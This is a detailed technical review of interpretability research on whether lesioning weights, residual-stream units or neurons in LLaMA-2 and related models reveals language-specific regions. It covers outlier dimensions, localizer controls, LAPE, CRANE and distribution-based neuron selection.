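hₖ[j] = h₀[j] + (a₁·o₁ + m₁·d₁) + … + (aₖ·oₖ + mₖ·dₖ)

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results. The unit is this whole sum, starting with the value from the embedding table.

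Suppose the coordinate starts at 1 and the first three layers add 2, −0.5 and 3, bringing it to 5.5. Zeroing the unit after layer 3 sets the coordinate to 0. Zeroing column j of the two writing matrices in layer 3 removes only the 3 that layer added, leaving 2.5. If layer 4 then adds 1, the coordinate is 1 in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

Zeroing any other weights in a single layer doesn't have the same effect as zeroing the unit. Zeroing row j of the reading matrices in layer 4 stops that layer from reading the coordinate, but layer 5 can still read it. Zeroing all the weights that write to the coordinate, from the embedding table through layer 3, makes it 0 after layer 3, but it also makes it 0 in the input to layers 1 to 3, which changes what they compute.

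Zeroing a unit also changes the scale of every other coordinate that later layers receive. LLaMA divides the residual stream vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared value, before passing it to each block. If 4,095 coordinates each have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100, the root mean square is about 1.86. Zeroing the large coordinate lowers the root mean square to about 1, so every other coordinate is about 86% larger when it enters the next block.

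The closest match in the fine-tuning studies is the experiment that singled out coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the 13B model. For each coordinate j, Zhao and colleagues changed column j of the output and down matrices in all 40 layers, about 758,000 weights. Doing the same to coordinate 2800 left perplexity at 5.86. This resembles zeroing the coordinate after every layer, except that the value from the embedding table remains. The 2024 paper also describes the disturbance as random new values, not zeros.

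Zhao and colleagues' most striking result is that changing one weight can disable the model, but this change differs from zeroing a unit. After dividing by the root mean square, LLaMA multiplies each coordinate by its own weight. Zhao and colleagues reset this weight to 1 for coordinate 2100 in the second layer, just before attention, and perplexity rose from 5.9 to about 83,000. They treat this as similar to disturbing the columns that write to the coordinate, but the weight affects only the copy of the residual stream that attention reads, not the stream itself.

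The reset probably also amplified this coordinate instead of removing it. Multiplying the weight by 4 raised perplexity to 258, and multiplying it by 10 raised perplexity to 4,363. The reset did still more harm, so it most likely made the weight over ten times larger. The model had apparently learned to scale this coordinate down before attention, and the reset undid this.

### Importance for text and response to sentences

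If "language-specific" is taken in the first sense, as serving language rather than other abilities, the main weakness of the fine-tuning methods is that they have no non-language condition. Adding more languages does not supply one. Cui and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that "core" means consistently important under their training objectives and does not guarantee that all languages share a single algorithm.

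Even "consistently important" is too strong, because Cui and colleagues add up the scores for three languages. A weight with scores of 9, 0 and 0 would rank above one with 2.5 in each language. The Fudan group's sum over six languages has the same problem. Ranking each weight by its lowest score in any language would better fit the idea of a common core.

For single-language regions, which concern the second sense, the other languages serve as the comparison condition. Cui and colleagues convert each weight's score to a percentile in each of three languages, then take its percentile in the target language and subtract the higher of the other two. A weight at the 95th percentile for French, the 40th for English and the 30th for Chinese gets 55 points as a French weight. A weight at the 99th for French, the 98th for English and the 60th for Chinese gets only 1 point, though it matters more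 for French than the first weight does. The same subtraction would work for the first sense, with computer code and equations in place of the other languages.

The localizer has a control condition, but it measures response, not causal use. Three invented units show what can go wrong:

- Unit A has an average magnitude of 6 on sentences and 2 on non-words, but later layers ignore it. The localizer selects it, although removing it would do nothing.
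- Unit B has a magnitude of 4 on both and carries information about plural endings, which non-words can have too. Grammar depends on it, but the localizer misses it.
- Unit C falls from 6 on non-words to 2 on sentences, and later layers use the low value as a sign that the text is normal. The localizer misses it too, because it keeps only units that respond more to sentences.

Zeroing the selected units would reveal a selection made up entirely of units like A. It can't reveal what the selection missed.

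Evidence from other localizers suggests that this gap matters in practice. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which shares two authors with the original localizer paper, tested the reasoning and theory-of-mind localizers on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not harm performance significantly more than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On the MATH problems, zeroing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more harm than zeroing the top ones. Zeroing the arithmetic localizer's units also harmed theory-of-mind performance more than zeroing the theory-of-mind units did. Zeroing a unit that is already near zero changes almost nothing, so many of the lowest-ranked units must have been active on the test problems. The language localizer has a better record than these two.

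One way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to multiply the difference in activation by a gradient. Hanna and colleagues start from a score of this type for the connections between a model's components:

estimated effect = (activation on altered input − activation on original input) × gradient

If this method were applied to units, with a sentence as the original input and non-words as the altered one, unit A would score near zero because its gradient is near zero. The method could find unit C but would still miss unit B, which doesn't change. Hanna and colleagues warn that the simple version is often inaccurate, so they average the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

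### An overlap that nobody seems to have measured

Studies of each approach have used LLaMA-2-7B and 13B, but no published study seems to have run both approaches on the same model. Cui and colleagues compare their damaged models with the human language network but do not run the contrast between sentences and non-words on those models.

Wu and colleagues made the closest comparison, using neurons specific to Chinese or English ("language-specific" in the second sense). They ranked the neurons once by gradient times activation and once by the difference in activation between the languages. Zeroing the neurons affected one language more than the other, and which language was affected more depended on the ranking. This is a good reason not to assume that the core region and the language units are the same.

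Measuring the overlap in LLaMA-2-7B would require converting weights to units. For each unit, one could count the core-region weights among the 15,104 that write to its coordinate in that layer and the 34,304 that read it in the next layer, or those in the output matrix that read it after the last layer. With 1% of weights in the core region, the average unit would have about 494 of them. One could then compare the 1,310 units with the highest counts to the 1,310 language units. This count leaves out the weights in earlier layers that also write to the coordinate, so it would be worth repeating with them included.

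Intersection over union, which Hanna and colleagues use for circuits, is a standard measure of overlap. It divides the number of units two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of 1,310 units would share about 13, a score of 0.5%. If the two methods' sets shared 400 units, the score would be 400 / 2,220, or 18%.

That chance level is too easy to beat, because the same coordinate counts as a separate unit after each layer. The 2024 Fudan paper identifies 1512 and 2533 as outlier dimensions of the 7B model. If both methods selected these two coordinates after all 32 layers, they would share 64 units, five times the chance level, but agree on only two coordinates. A fairer baseline would shuffle whole coordinates, keeping each coordinate's units from all layers together. The comparison should also be run without the outliers.

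A low overlap would not prove that the methods found parts with different functions, because Tsvilodub and colleagues saw similar damage from quite different sets of units. Running each method's tests on the parts found by the other would also help. Zeroing the core region and running BLiMP would show how much grammar survives. Zeroing the language units and measuring perplexity in the Fudan group's 30 languages would show whether units chosen with English sentences also matter for Greek or Korean.

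## Whether the damage from zeroing is specific to language

Both approaches infer that the core region or the language units are where a model's language is, because zeroing them ruins it. Hanna and colleagues object that this does not follow in either case, since zeroing a part can disrupt the rest of the model whatever that part was for. The Fudan group also never checked whether removing its core region harms language more than other abilities. The localizer, meanwhile, may have picked outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the residual stream with values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Even storing these values less precisely severely damages a model, so zeroing them would disable it regardless of what they do for language.

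Hanna and colleagues did not rerun either method with better controls. Their objection shows that the evidence for a language region is incomplete, but such a region may still exist. The objection concerns specificity in the first sense, which is whether the region serves language rather than other abilities.

### How a zero can do harm by itself

Suppose a coordinate of the residual stream averages 100 on sentences and 99 on strings of non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both. With 240 stimuli of each kind, its t-value is 21.9, high enough that a localizer might well select it. Its average differs by only 1 between the two kinds of text, but zeroing it changes its value by about 100. Later layers have only received values near 100 from this coordinate, so if the model then fails, the failure may have nothing to do with the difference between sentences and non-words. Setting the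 coordinate to its overall average, 99.5, would remove that difference and change little else.

Some of the Fudan group's figures look like this kind of disruption. In the relearning test in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, the 7B model without its highest-scoring 1% of weights had a perplexity of about 255 million on Chinese and 4.2 million on English before any retraining. Guessing evenly across the vocabulary would give a perplexity of only 32,000, so removing the weights did more than erase information. The model may also have lost its language, but we can't tell from these figures.

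One remedy is to replace a unit's activation with a mean instead of zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in seven models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, half of the sentence pairs were used to find the units that respond more to grammatical sentences than to their ungrammatical partners, and the other half were used to test the models. Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. Replacing activations with a mean lowered accuracy by 7.9% for the chosen units and 5.8% for random ones, so the difference between them shrank by about two thirds.

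This result may not count against the localizer, because every replaced unit received the same value, the mean over all units in all layers, rather than its own mean. In most of the models this value was very close to zero, so the test was nearly the same as zeroing. For five of the seven models, the damage from the two methods had a correlation of about 0.99 or higher across phenomena. In GPT2-XL the mean was often clearly different from zero, so many units received a value that was probably unusual for them, which may be why replacing random units did more harm. The experiment did not test setting each unit to its own mean.

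Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on weights in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They zeroed part or all of one matrix in one layer of five models with about a billion parameters, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia. Setting the weights to their average instead of to zero gave similar results. But the entries of a weight matrix usually average close to zero, so this check is probably also weaker than it sounds. Roll and colleagues treat such a lesion as a stress test of the model, not as evidence of what the removed part normally does.

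### The outlier dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B

The Fudan group identified coordinates 2100 and 4743 as the outlier dimensions of the 13B model. Resetting one normalisation weight for coordinate 2100 disabled the model, whereas the same reset for coordinates 2800 and 4200 left perplexity at 5.86. Even multiplying the weight for coordinate 2100 by 4 made the model continue "Fudan University is located in" with strings like "tet tet at tete tette". With the weight for coordinate 4200 multiplied by 4, it answered in fluent English that the university is in Shanghai.

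Other models have similar weak points. Subramanian and colleagues ruined five models by removing only one to six weights. Six weights are too few to contain a language, so it is more likely that everything the model computes depends on a few values staying in their usual range.

Researchers disagree about what the outlier dimensions do. Studies cited by the Fudan group have linked them to the position of a word in the text and to knowledge about particular tasks, so they may carry useful information. The damage from zeroing them is still poor evidence for a language region, because a model without them would probably fail at arithmetic too.

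### Are the outliers among the language units?

Two outlier coordinates in each of the 13B model's 40 layers make 80 units. The smallest localizer lesion removes 0.125% of the model's 204,800 units, or 256, so it could include all 80. A random control of 256 units would contain 0.1 of them on average, and even a random 1% of the model would contain only 0.8. If the language units included the outliers, the comparison with random units would show a large difference for reasons unrelated to language.

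No published study seems to have checked whether coordinates 2100 and 4743 are among the units the localizer selects. Checking would only require running the localizer once and looking for the two coordinates in its output.

The lesion results give some indirect evidence about whether the zeroed units included the outliers. LLaMA-2-13B still did well on SyntaxGym after AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed 256 language units. Zeroing both outlier coordinates after all 40 layers should have done far more damage, so this smallest lesion probably missed most of them. The score collapsed when the lesion grew to 1,024 units, which could have included the outliers. The 7B model, which has 64 outlier units by the same count, already did much worse after a lesion of 163 units. This would be expected if the lesion included the outliers, but there are many other possible reasons.

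### Why size alone does not select a unit

Hanna and colleagues argue that methods based on activation differences tend to find outliers because outliers have large values in general. This would be true of a method that ranked units by the raw difference between two averages, but a t-value does not depend on scale. If every value of a unit were 20 times as large, the difference between its averages and the standard error that the t-test divides by would both be 20 times as large.

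Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the localizer selects units just for being large or variable. For each grammatical phenomenon, they took 1,000 grammatical sentences and arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical. They split the resulting false pairs into two groups and ran the localizer on each. If it selected units for being large or variable, it would select the same ones both times. The two selections shared only 1.03% of their units, which is what chance would give. With real labels, the selections from two halves of the data shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. No unit in any of the seven models was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which also counts against the idea that the localizer automatically selects outliers.

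The t-test therefore prevents outliers from being selected for their size alone, but it can still select those that respond reliably to the difference between the stimuli, as the coordinate that averages 100 and 99 does. Sentences and non-words differ much more than a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical partner, particularly in how the tokenizer splits them, so an outlier has more differences to respond to. The t-test also doesn't measure how much damage zeroing a unit will do. AlKhamissi and colleagues measured each unit only at the last token, but a lesion affects every position. A coordinate could have ordinary values at the end of a text and extreme ones at the beginning, in which case its t-value would not show that zeroing it was dangerous.

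### Removing vital dimensions but sparing the outliers

The Fudan group anticipated the objection about outliers and tested whether its core region still mattered without them. It removed the rows or columns of each matrix with the highest total importance scores, in every layer, first including the outlier dimensions and then leaving their weights untouched. These are the perplexities of the 13B model, which scores 5.9 when intact:

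| Dimensions removed per matrix | Attention and feed-forward, outliers included | Attention and feed-forward, outliers spared | Feed-forward only, outliers included | Feed-forward only, outliers spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,218 | 11.1 | 155 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 37,344 | 77.5 | 33,996 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 41,841 | 591 | 32,573 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 465,740 | 513,998 | 524,868 | 45.4 |

(The paper also gives 62,580 for the first figure in the last row. The corresponding result for the 7B model is 62,760, so this looks like a copying error with two digits swapped.)

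When the group removed one dimension per matrix, nearly all the damage came from the outliers. When it removed ten, about 0.1% of the model's weights, the model collapsed whether or not the outliers were spared. Removing ten random dimensions per matrix raised perplexity only to 7.0. The 7B model depended even more on its other important dimensions, since removing three per matrix raised its perplexity to about 57,000 with the outliers spared and 73,000 with them removed too. The outliers therefore do not fully explain why removing the core region is so destructive.

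The outliers explain most of the damage in the feed-forward blocks. In the 7B model, removing ten feed-forward dimensions per matrix gave a perplexity of about 239,000 when the outliers were included and 16.9 when they were spared. Sparing the outliers made little difference in attention when the rows and columns removed were those belonging to particular attention heads. Removing ten of these per matrix raised the 7B model's perplexity to about 870 with or without the outliers.

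Removing attention and feed-forward weights together did far more damage than removing either alone. With the outliers spared, removing ten attention dimensions per matrix in the 13B model gave a perplexity of 121, and removing ten feed-forward dimensions gave 45. The combined lesion gave 514,000, even though it removed fewer feed-forward weights than the feed-forward lesion did. The group concludes that the dimensions of the core region are tightly interrelated. But a model would also show this jump if it can compensate for moderate disturbances and fails completely once they exceed some limit. Any set of heavily used weights might behave like this.

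The experiment rules out the simplest version of the objection, that two outlier coordinates account for all the damage. It does not show that the remaining dimensions serve language, since the group again measured only perplexity. It also removed whole rows and columns rather than the scattered 1% of weights that make up the core region. It provides no evidence about the localizer, which chooses units differently.

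### When the lowest-ranked units do the most harm

Comparing selected units only with random ones can be misleading, as results for theory of mind and mathematics show. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, compares the highest-ranked 1% of units with the lowest-ranked 1% and with 15 random draws. The lowest-ranked units did the most harm on the MATH problems, and the arithmetic units did more harm on theory-of-mind stories than the theory-of-mind units did.

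Jamaa and colleagues describe the lowest-ranked units as those least active during a task, which makes the MATH result puzzling. The sign of the t-value may explain it. If the ranking keeps the sign, as the original localizer does, the bottom 1% contains the units that respond most reliably to the control condition, in this case easy sums. Like the top 1%, these units consistently distinguish the two conditions, but in the opposite direction, whereas most units in a random set hardly distinguish them.

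The scoring method may also have mattered. The original localizer study scored reasoning answers by the probabilities the model gave them, so even a badly damaged model always chose an answer. Jamaa and colleagues had the model write its answer. This is closer to how people use a model, but if zeroing units makes the model write gibberish, the result counts as a failure at mathematics or theory of mind. Zeroing arithmetic units might therefore lower scores on the story tasks even if those units play no role in reasoning about people.

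These results do not transfer directly to the language localizer, which uses many more stimuli than the theory-of-mind one, and zeroing its units clearly did more harm than zeroing random ones. But the results suggest a better control, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues would zero the 1% of units with the most negative t-values, those that respond more to non-words than to sentences. If this damaged grammar just as badly, the language units' preference for sentences would not be what makes them important.

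### An aphasia model in which the choice of units hardly mattered

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, compared the errors of a damaged model with those of 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke. Their model, LLaVA 1.6, takes images as well as text, and its language part has the same 40 layers and 5,120 coordinates as LLaMA-2-13B. Of the 175 drawings in a standard naming test, they used only the 158 that the intact model named correctly.

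They then damaged one layer at a time by multiplying weights by random factors. They defined a unit as one coordinate together with all the weights in a layer that line up with it, and disturbed between 10% and 100% of the units in the layer. The typical change to a weight was larger than the weight itself. A classifier sorted the answers into seven types, such as correct names, related words ("corn" for peas), invented words and no answer. A lesion matched a patient on a given type if their counts of that type differed by no more than one patient's counts would normally differ between two tests.

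The main analysis did not target language units. As a control, Yang and colleagues ranked the units by how differently they responded to the drawings and damaged only the highest-ranked ones. With these localized units, 58.3% of patients had a match on at least six of the seven types, and 36.7% had a match on all seven. Without localization, the figures were 59.4% and 37.4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a random set of units of the same size works just as well.

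This is a problem for anyone who takes a resemblance to aphasia as evidence that the right units were found, but it is weak evidence against the language localizer. The units were localized with a contrast between drawings instead of one between sentences and non-words. The smallest lesion disturbed 512 units in a single layer, twice as many as AlKhamissi and colleagues' smallest lesion removed from a whole 13B model. The localized and random sets also become more alike as the lesions grow, and at 100% they are identical. Finally, the paper describes the comparison condition inconsistently, as noise in every unit of the layer in one place and as noise in a random subset in another.

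Matching patients is also fairly easy with so many lesions to choose from. There were 4,000 combinations of layer, number of units and noise level, each run with 50 random draws. Picking just five combinations at random for each patient gave a match on six types for 35% of patients. Because matches are so easy to get, this measure might not show a difference between localized and random units even if there were one.

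In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues matched 81% of patients on at least six types when they used noise and 54% when they replaced the weights with zeros. The results of zeroing also varied about four times as much between random draws as the results of noise. They suggest that some sets of units are critical and others redundant. This would make sense if the model had a few vital coordinates. If a layer had two, a random 10% of its units would include at least one 19% of the time, and a random 50% would do so 75% of the time. The effects of noise would vary less because it distorts the weights without removing them. However, Yang and colleagues also tested a second form of zeroing that should have been equivalent, and it produced exact matches for 26.5% of patients, compared with 6.7% for the first. Some of the variation must therefore come from details of how they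 ran the experiments.

### A lesion that spares other abilities

The strongest evidence that a lesion can be specific to language comes from Han and colleagues. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of inputs that differ slightly but need different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". To estimate each neuron's effect on the answer, they multiplied the change in its activation by a gradient, and they selected the top 0.1% of neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the other input in the pair and tested the model on the remaining tasks.

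| Neurons selected for | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Formal reasoning here includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. Zeroing the language neurons therefore caused damage specific to language, in a test that has never been run on the core region or the language units. The results for reasoning neurons also make it unlikely that language is simply the most fragile ability.

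Swapping activations between similar inputs also has a weakness. "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" are equally well formed, so neurons that handle grammar should have nearly the same values on both. Swapping those values would change almost nothing, even if the model needed these neurons to do the sum. The small drop on other tasks could therefore mean that the neurons are irrelevant to arithmetic, or only that they do not encode the difference between 15 and 16. Zeroing them would distinguish the two cases. Han and colleagues found similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their mean, which makes the first explanation much more plausible.

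So zeroing does not always cause general damage. The damage depends largely on what gets zeroed, and removing a feed-forward neuron is a much smaller intervention than removing a unit of the residual stream. Han and colleagues also selected neurons by their estimated effect on a particular answer. Their success is a reason to think that large models have parts specific to language, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuning methods or the localizer find them.

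### Controls that would show specificity

Several controls would help show whether the core region or the language units serve language specifically. Most of these controls can be run with existing methods.

| Control | Result expected if the part is specific to language |
|---|---|
| Zero other units with equally large activations, in the same layers | Much less harm to grammar |
| Zero the units that respond most reliably to non-words | Much less harm to grammar |
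| Set each unit to its own average | Grammar still fails |
| Increase the lesion in small steps | Grammar fails well before other abilities |
| Test on tasks that need little language | Little or no harm |

Matching control coordinates by activation size would address the outliers most directly, but few coordinates in the 13B model could match 2100 and 4743. It would make sense to repeat the lesion with those two left intact, as the Fudan group did with weights.

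It is important to increase the lesion size in small steps because a large enough lesion makes any model fail at everything. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed 0.5% of units, removing grammar units did about five times as much harm as removing random ones. At 5% of units, the difference was much smaller, with accuracy falling by 15.2% for grammar units and 12.7% for random ones. The right lesion size also depends on the model. Roll and colleagues produced symptoms by damaging a single matrix in a 1B model, but found none when they did this in a 7B model.

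The Fudan group's main lesions were much too large to show whether the damage was specific to language, since even the smallest raised perplexity to hundreds of thousands or more. But one of its side experiments, which removed a single dimension per matrix and spared the outliers, was about the right size. It raised the 13B model's perplexity only from 5.9 to 11.1. That model should still be able to answer many questions, so one could test whether its grammar had worsened more than its arithmetic.

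Roll and colleagues separated the kind of damage from the amount in another way, by comparing attention and feed-forward lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms overall. Feed-forward lesions still led more often to vague content, repetition and wandering off the topic, so the two types of lesion differ in more than severity. All the prompts tested language, so the comparison cannot show that either lesion spares other abilities. The same matching would work for a language lesion and a random one. The random lesion would be made large enough to raise perplexity as much as the language lesion does, and the two lesioned models would then be compared on arithmetic or code.

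The most important tasks to add are those that need little language. The localizer team likens its lesioned models to stroke patients but has not shown that the models keep their non-language abilities. In EPFL's article, AlKhamissi asks whether a model that also takes images could still identify objects or do mathematics without its language units. Naming a picture would be a poor test because the answer is a word. Better tests would be choosing which of four pictures completes a pattern or continuing a sequence of numbers.

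If a task must use written instructions, it may be possible to lesion the model only after it has read them. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal produces symptoms of specific types of aphasia. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 settings. A version that lesioned weights succeeded in 25, which the researchers attribute to more general breakdown. They then kept the heads in place while the model read the prompt and removed them only while it wrote its answer. This undid 53 of 54 lesions, so nearly all the damage depended on the heads being missing during reading. If language units behave in the same way, a lesioned model that fails a word problem has probably failed to take in the question, and its failure is weak evidence about whether it can still reason.

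## Neurons for one language: activity compared with causal effect

Parts of a model may also be "language-specific" in the second sense, serving one language rather than another. The Fudan group used gradients from fine-tuning to look for such weights. Most other researchers look for neurons in the feed-forward blocks, without training the model further. They disagree about whether the neurons most active on Chinese text are the ones the model's performance in Chinese depends on.

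### Counting how often a neuron is active

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the best-known method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through a model and counted, for each neuron, the share of tokens on which its activation was positive. They then divided each neuron's shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

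LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₖ ln qₖ)

Here q₁ to qₖ are the normalised shares for k languages. The entropy is 0 if a neuron is active in only one language, and it reaches its maximum, ln k, if the neuron is active equally often in all of them. Three invented neurons show how the score behaves with three languages, where the maximum is 1.10:

| Neuron | Active on English, Chinese and Vietnamese tokens | Normalised | Entropy |
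|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4%, 72%, 4% | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39 |
| B | 50%, 60%, 40% | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.04%, 0.72%, 0.04% | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.39 |

For neuron A, the three terms are 0.15, 0.09 and 0.15. Neuron A favours Chinese and neuron B has almost no preference. Neuron C gets the same score as A although it is hardly ever active, so entropy alone is not enough to select neurons. Tang and colleagues keep a neuron only if it is among the 1% with the lowest entropy and is active often enough in at least one language, which in LLaMA-2-70B means on more than 51.5% of tokens. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, describes the method as highly dependent on these cut-offs.

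Zeroing one language's neurons in LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity mostly in that language. Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the 70B model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. The average score for Chinese fell from 4.30 to 2.46 when the Chinese neurons were zeroed, but only to 4.18 when a random set was. Related languages were harder to separate. The average for Spanish fell from 3.51 to 2.01 without the Spanish neurons, but also to 2.29 without the French ones.

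Changing the neurons' activity can also change which language a model writes in. The 70B model originally answered only 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian. When the researchers raised the activity of the Indonesian neurons to its usual level on Indonesian text, the model answered 99% in Indonesian.

Most of the selected neurons are near the two ends of the model. The second layer of the 70B model has about 7,000 of them, while layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. Tang and colleagues think the first layers convert each language into a common representation and the last layers convert it back into words.

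They also tried a version of the relative-change method. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 52,000 instructions in each language and selected the weights that changed little in one or two languages but a lot in the others. Zeroing 1% of the weights, selected this way, produced no clear pattern by language. This suggests that stability during fine-tuning is a poor indicator of which language a weight matters for, but it doesn't test the core region, which consists of weights that are stable in every language.

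### Language or script

Tang and colleagues asked the 70B model, in simplified Chinese, to describe the view from Mount Everest. Without its Chinese neurons, the model answered in traditional characters mixed with English. It could still write Chinese sentences, so it is unclear what these neurons do.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated language from script by rewriting Hindi and other languages in Latin letters. They ran LAPE on the original and romanised sentences, and the two sets of selected neurons typically had an intersection over union below 0.3. Romanised text also shared almost no neurons with English.

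Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the selection much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Thai and Korean, the overlap between the neurons selected from the original text and those selected from the shuffled text was often above 0.7. LAPE neurons therefore seem to respond mainly to characters and word pieces, and much less to word order. The results held in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, which translate romanised text fairly well, so a failure to understand the text does not explain them.

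The low overlap may still exaggerate the difference between scripts. A neuron that is active on 53% of tokens in one script and 50% in the other can pass the activity cut-off in the first and fail it in the second. Automatic romanisation also produces spellings that differ from what people type, so the model's training data may contain little text spelled this way.

Verma and colleagues then zeroed groups of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected for Hindi both before and after shuffling multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. Zeroing those it selected only before shuffling multiplied perplexity by 1.08. In another test, they replaced the activations of the neurons selected only for Hindi in its own script with the averages for English, and the model switched to fluent English. Some of these neurons apparently help determine which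 language the model writes, which is a different function from supplying the language's grammar.

### Selecting neurons by their relevance to the output

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that a neuron can be active mainly in one language without being necessary for it. Their method starts from the model's output and works backwards. At each layer it divides the output score among the values that produced it, keeping the total constant, until every neuron has a share, called its relevance. Repeating this over many texts gives each neuron a distribution of relevance values R for each language. The method then computes how peaked each distribution is:

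kurtosis = average of (R − mean of R)⁴ / (standard deviation of R)⁴

CRANE selects neurons whose relevance scores have high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in other languages, compared with the rest of the same layer. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, while the scores of a neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest have a kurtosis of 98.

Selecting neurons by the kurtosis of their relevance values is an odd way to look for necessary ones. Kurtosis stays the same if every relevance value is multiplied by ten, and it would be low for a neuron that contributes strongly and about equally to every Vietnamese sentence. The selection favours neurons that matter a lot on a few texts. Only zeroing the selected neurons can show whether the language depends on them.

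Le and Li did this in LLaMA-2-7B and scored the result with a measure they call LangSpec-F1:

precision = drop in target language / (drop in target language + largest drop in another language)

recall = drop in target language / original score in target language

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the results on multiple-choice tests with four options, where guessing scores 25%:

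| Neurons set to zero | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% | |
| English, by CRANE | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% | 0.33 |
| Chinese, by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.08 |
| Vietnamese, by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% | 0.47 |
| English, by LAPE | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% | 0.00 |
| Chinese, by LAPE | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 0.03 |
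| Vietnamese, by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% | 0.00 |

For the Vietnamese neurons, the drop in Vietnamese is 14.9 points and the largest drop in any other language is 10.6, so precision is 0.58, recall is 0.40 and the score is 0.47. Random sets of neurons of the same size scored between 0.06 and 0.15.

CRANE finds neurons that matter more than LAPE's, but they are not very specific to one language. Removing the Vietnamese neurons also halved the model's English score above guessing. Removing the Chinese neurons did more harm in Vietnamese and English than in Chinese, and their score of 0.08 is lower than the 0.15 for random neurons. Some of the differences between languages may be differences between tasks, because MMLU and C-Eval are exams, while Belebele consists of questions about short passages.

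The near-zero scores for LAPE are hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' results. The choice of test probably explains part of the difference. To pass an exam, a model only has to pick a letter, and many LAPE neurons are in the last layers, where the model turns its answer into words. Zeroing them could damage its written Chinese without changing its exam score. But Le and Li also had the model write answers, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10. Zeroing LAPE's Chinese neurons raised the average Chinese rating from 2.4 to 2.7, while zeroing CRANE's lowered it to 1.5. Tang and colleagues saw a large drop in a similar test, though their model was ten times the size and already wrote much better Chinese.

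### Comparing whole distributions of activation

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) identifies another weakness of LAPE, which is that it records only whether an activation is positive. A neuron with values around 1 on English and around 3 on Chinese distinguishes the two languages perfectly, but its entropy is at the maximum because it is always positive. Many recent models also allow slightly negative activations, which LAPE counts as inactive even though later layers receive them like any other value.

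The new method measures how much a neuron's activation distributions for two languages overlap. Suppose 60% of a neuron's English activations are low, 30% medium and 10% high, and the Chinese figures are 10%, 20% and 70%. The overlap is the sum of the smaller figures in each range, 10% + 20% + 10% = 40%. The method divides the languages into the two groups that overlap least and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It keeps the neuron only if the overlap between the groups is among the lowest 1%.

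The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with the same seven languages that Tang and colleagues used. To remove a neuron's contribution, they replaced its activation with its average over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, the damage to the target language per neuron was 4.9 times as large as with LAPE, and on FLORES+, a set of translated sentences, it was 5.4 times as large.

The biggest change is for English. LAPE found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2-70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and Tang and colleagues suggested that a model trained mostly on English needs few neurons just for English. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect, but replacing those found by overlap raised the English loss by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3. Some of the apparent shortage of English neurons is therefore probably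 due to counting only positive values.

Chinese shows the opposite pattern. Replacing the neurons assigned to Chinese alone raised the loss by only 0.01. About 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese also belonged to another language, most often Japanese, and replacing the Chinese and Japanese group raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Tang and colleagues had also found that the two languages shared about a quarter of their neurons. Whether a neuron counts as Chinese thus depends on which other languages are in the study, and without Japanese, most of the shared group would probably have counted as Chinese neurons.

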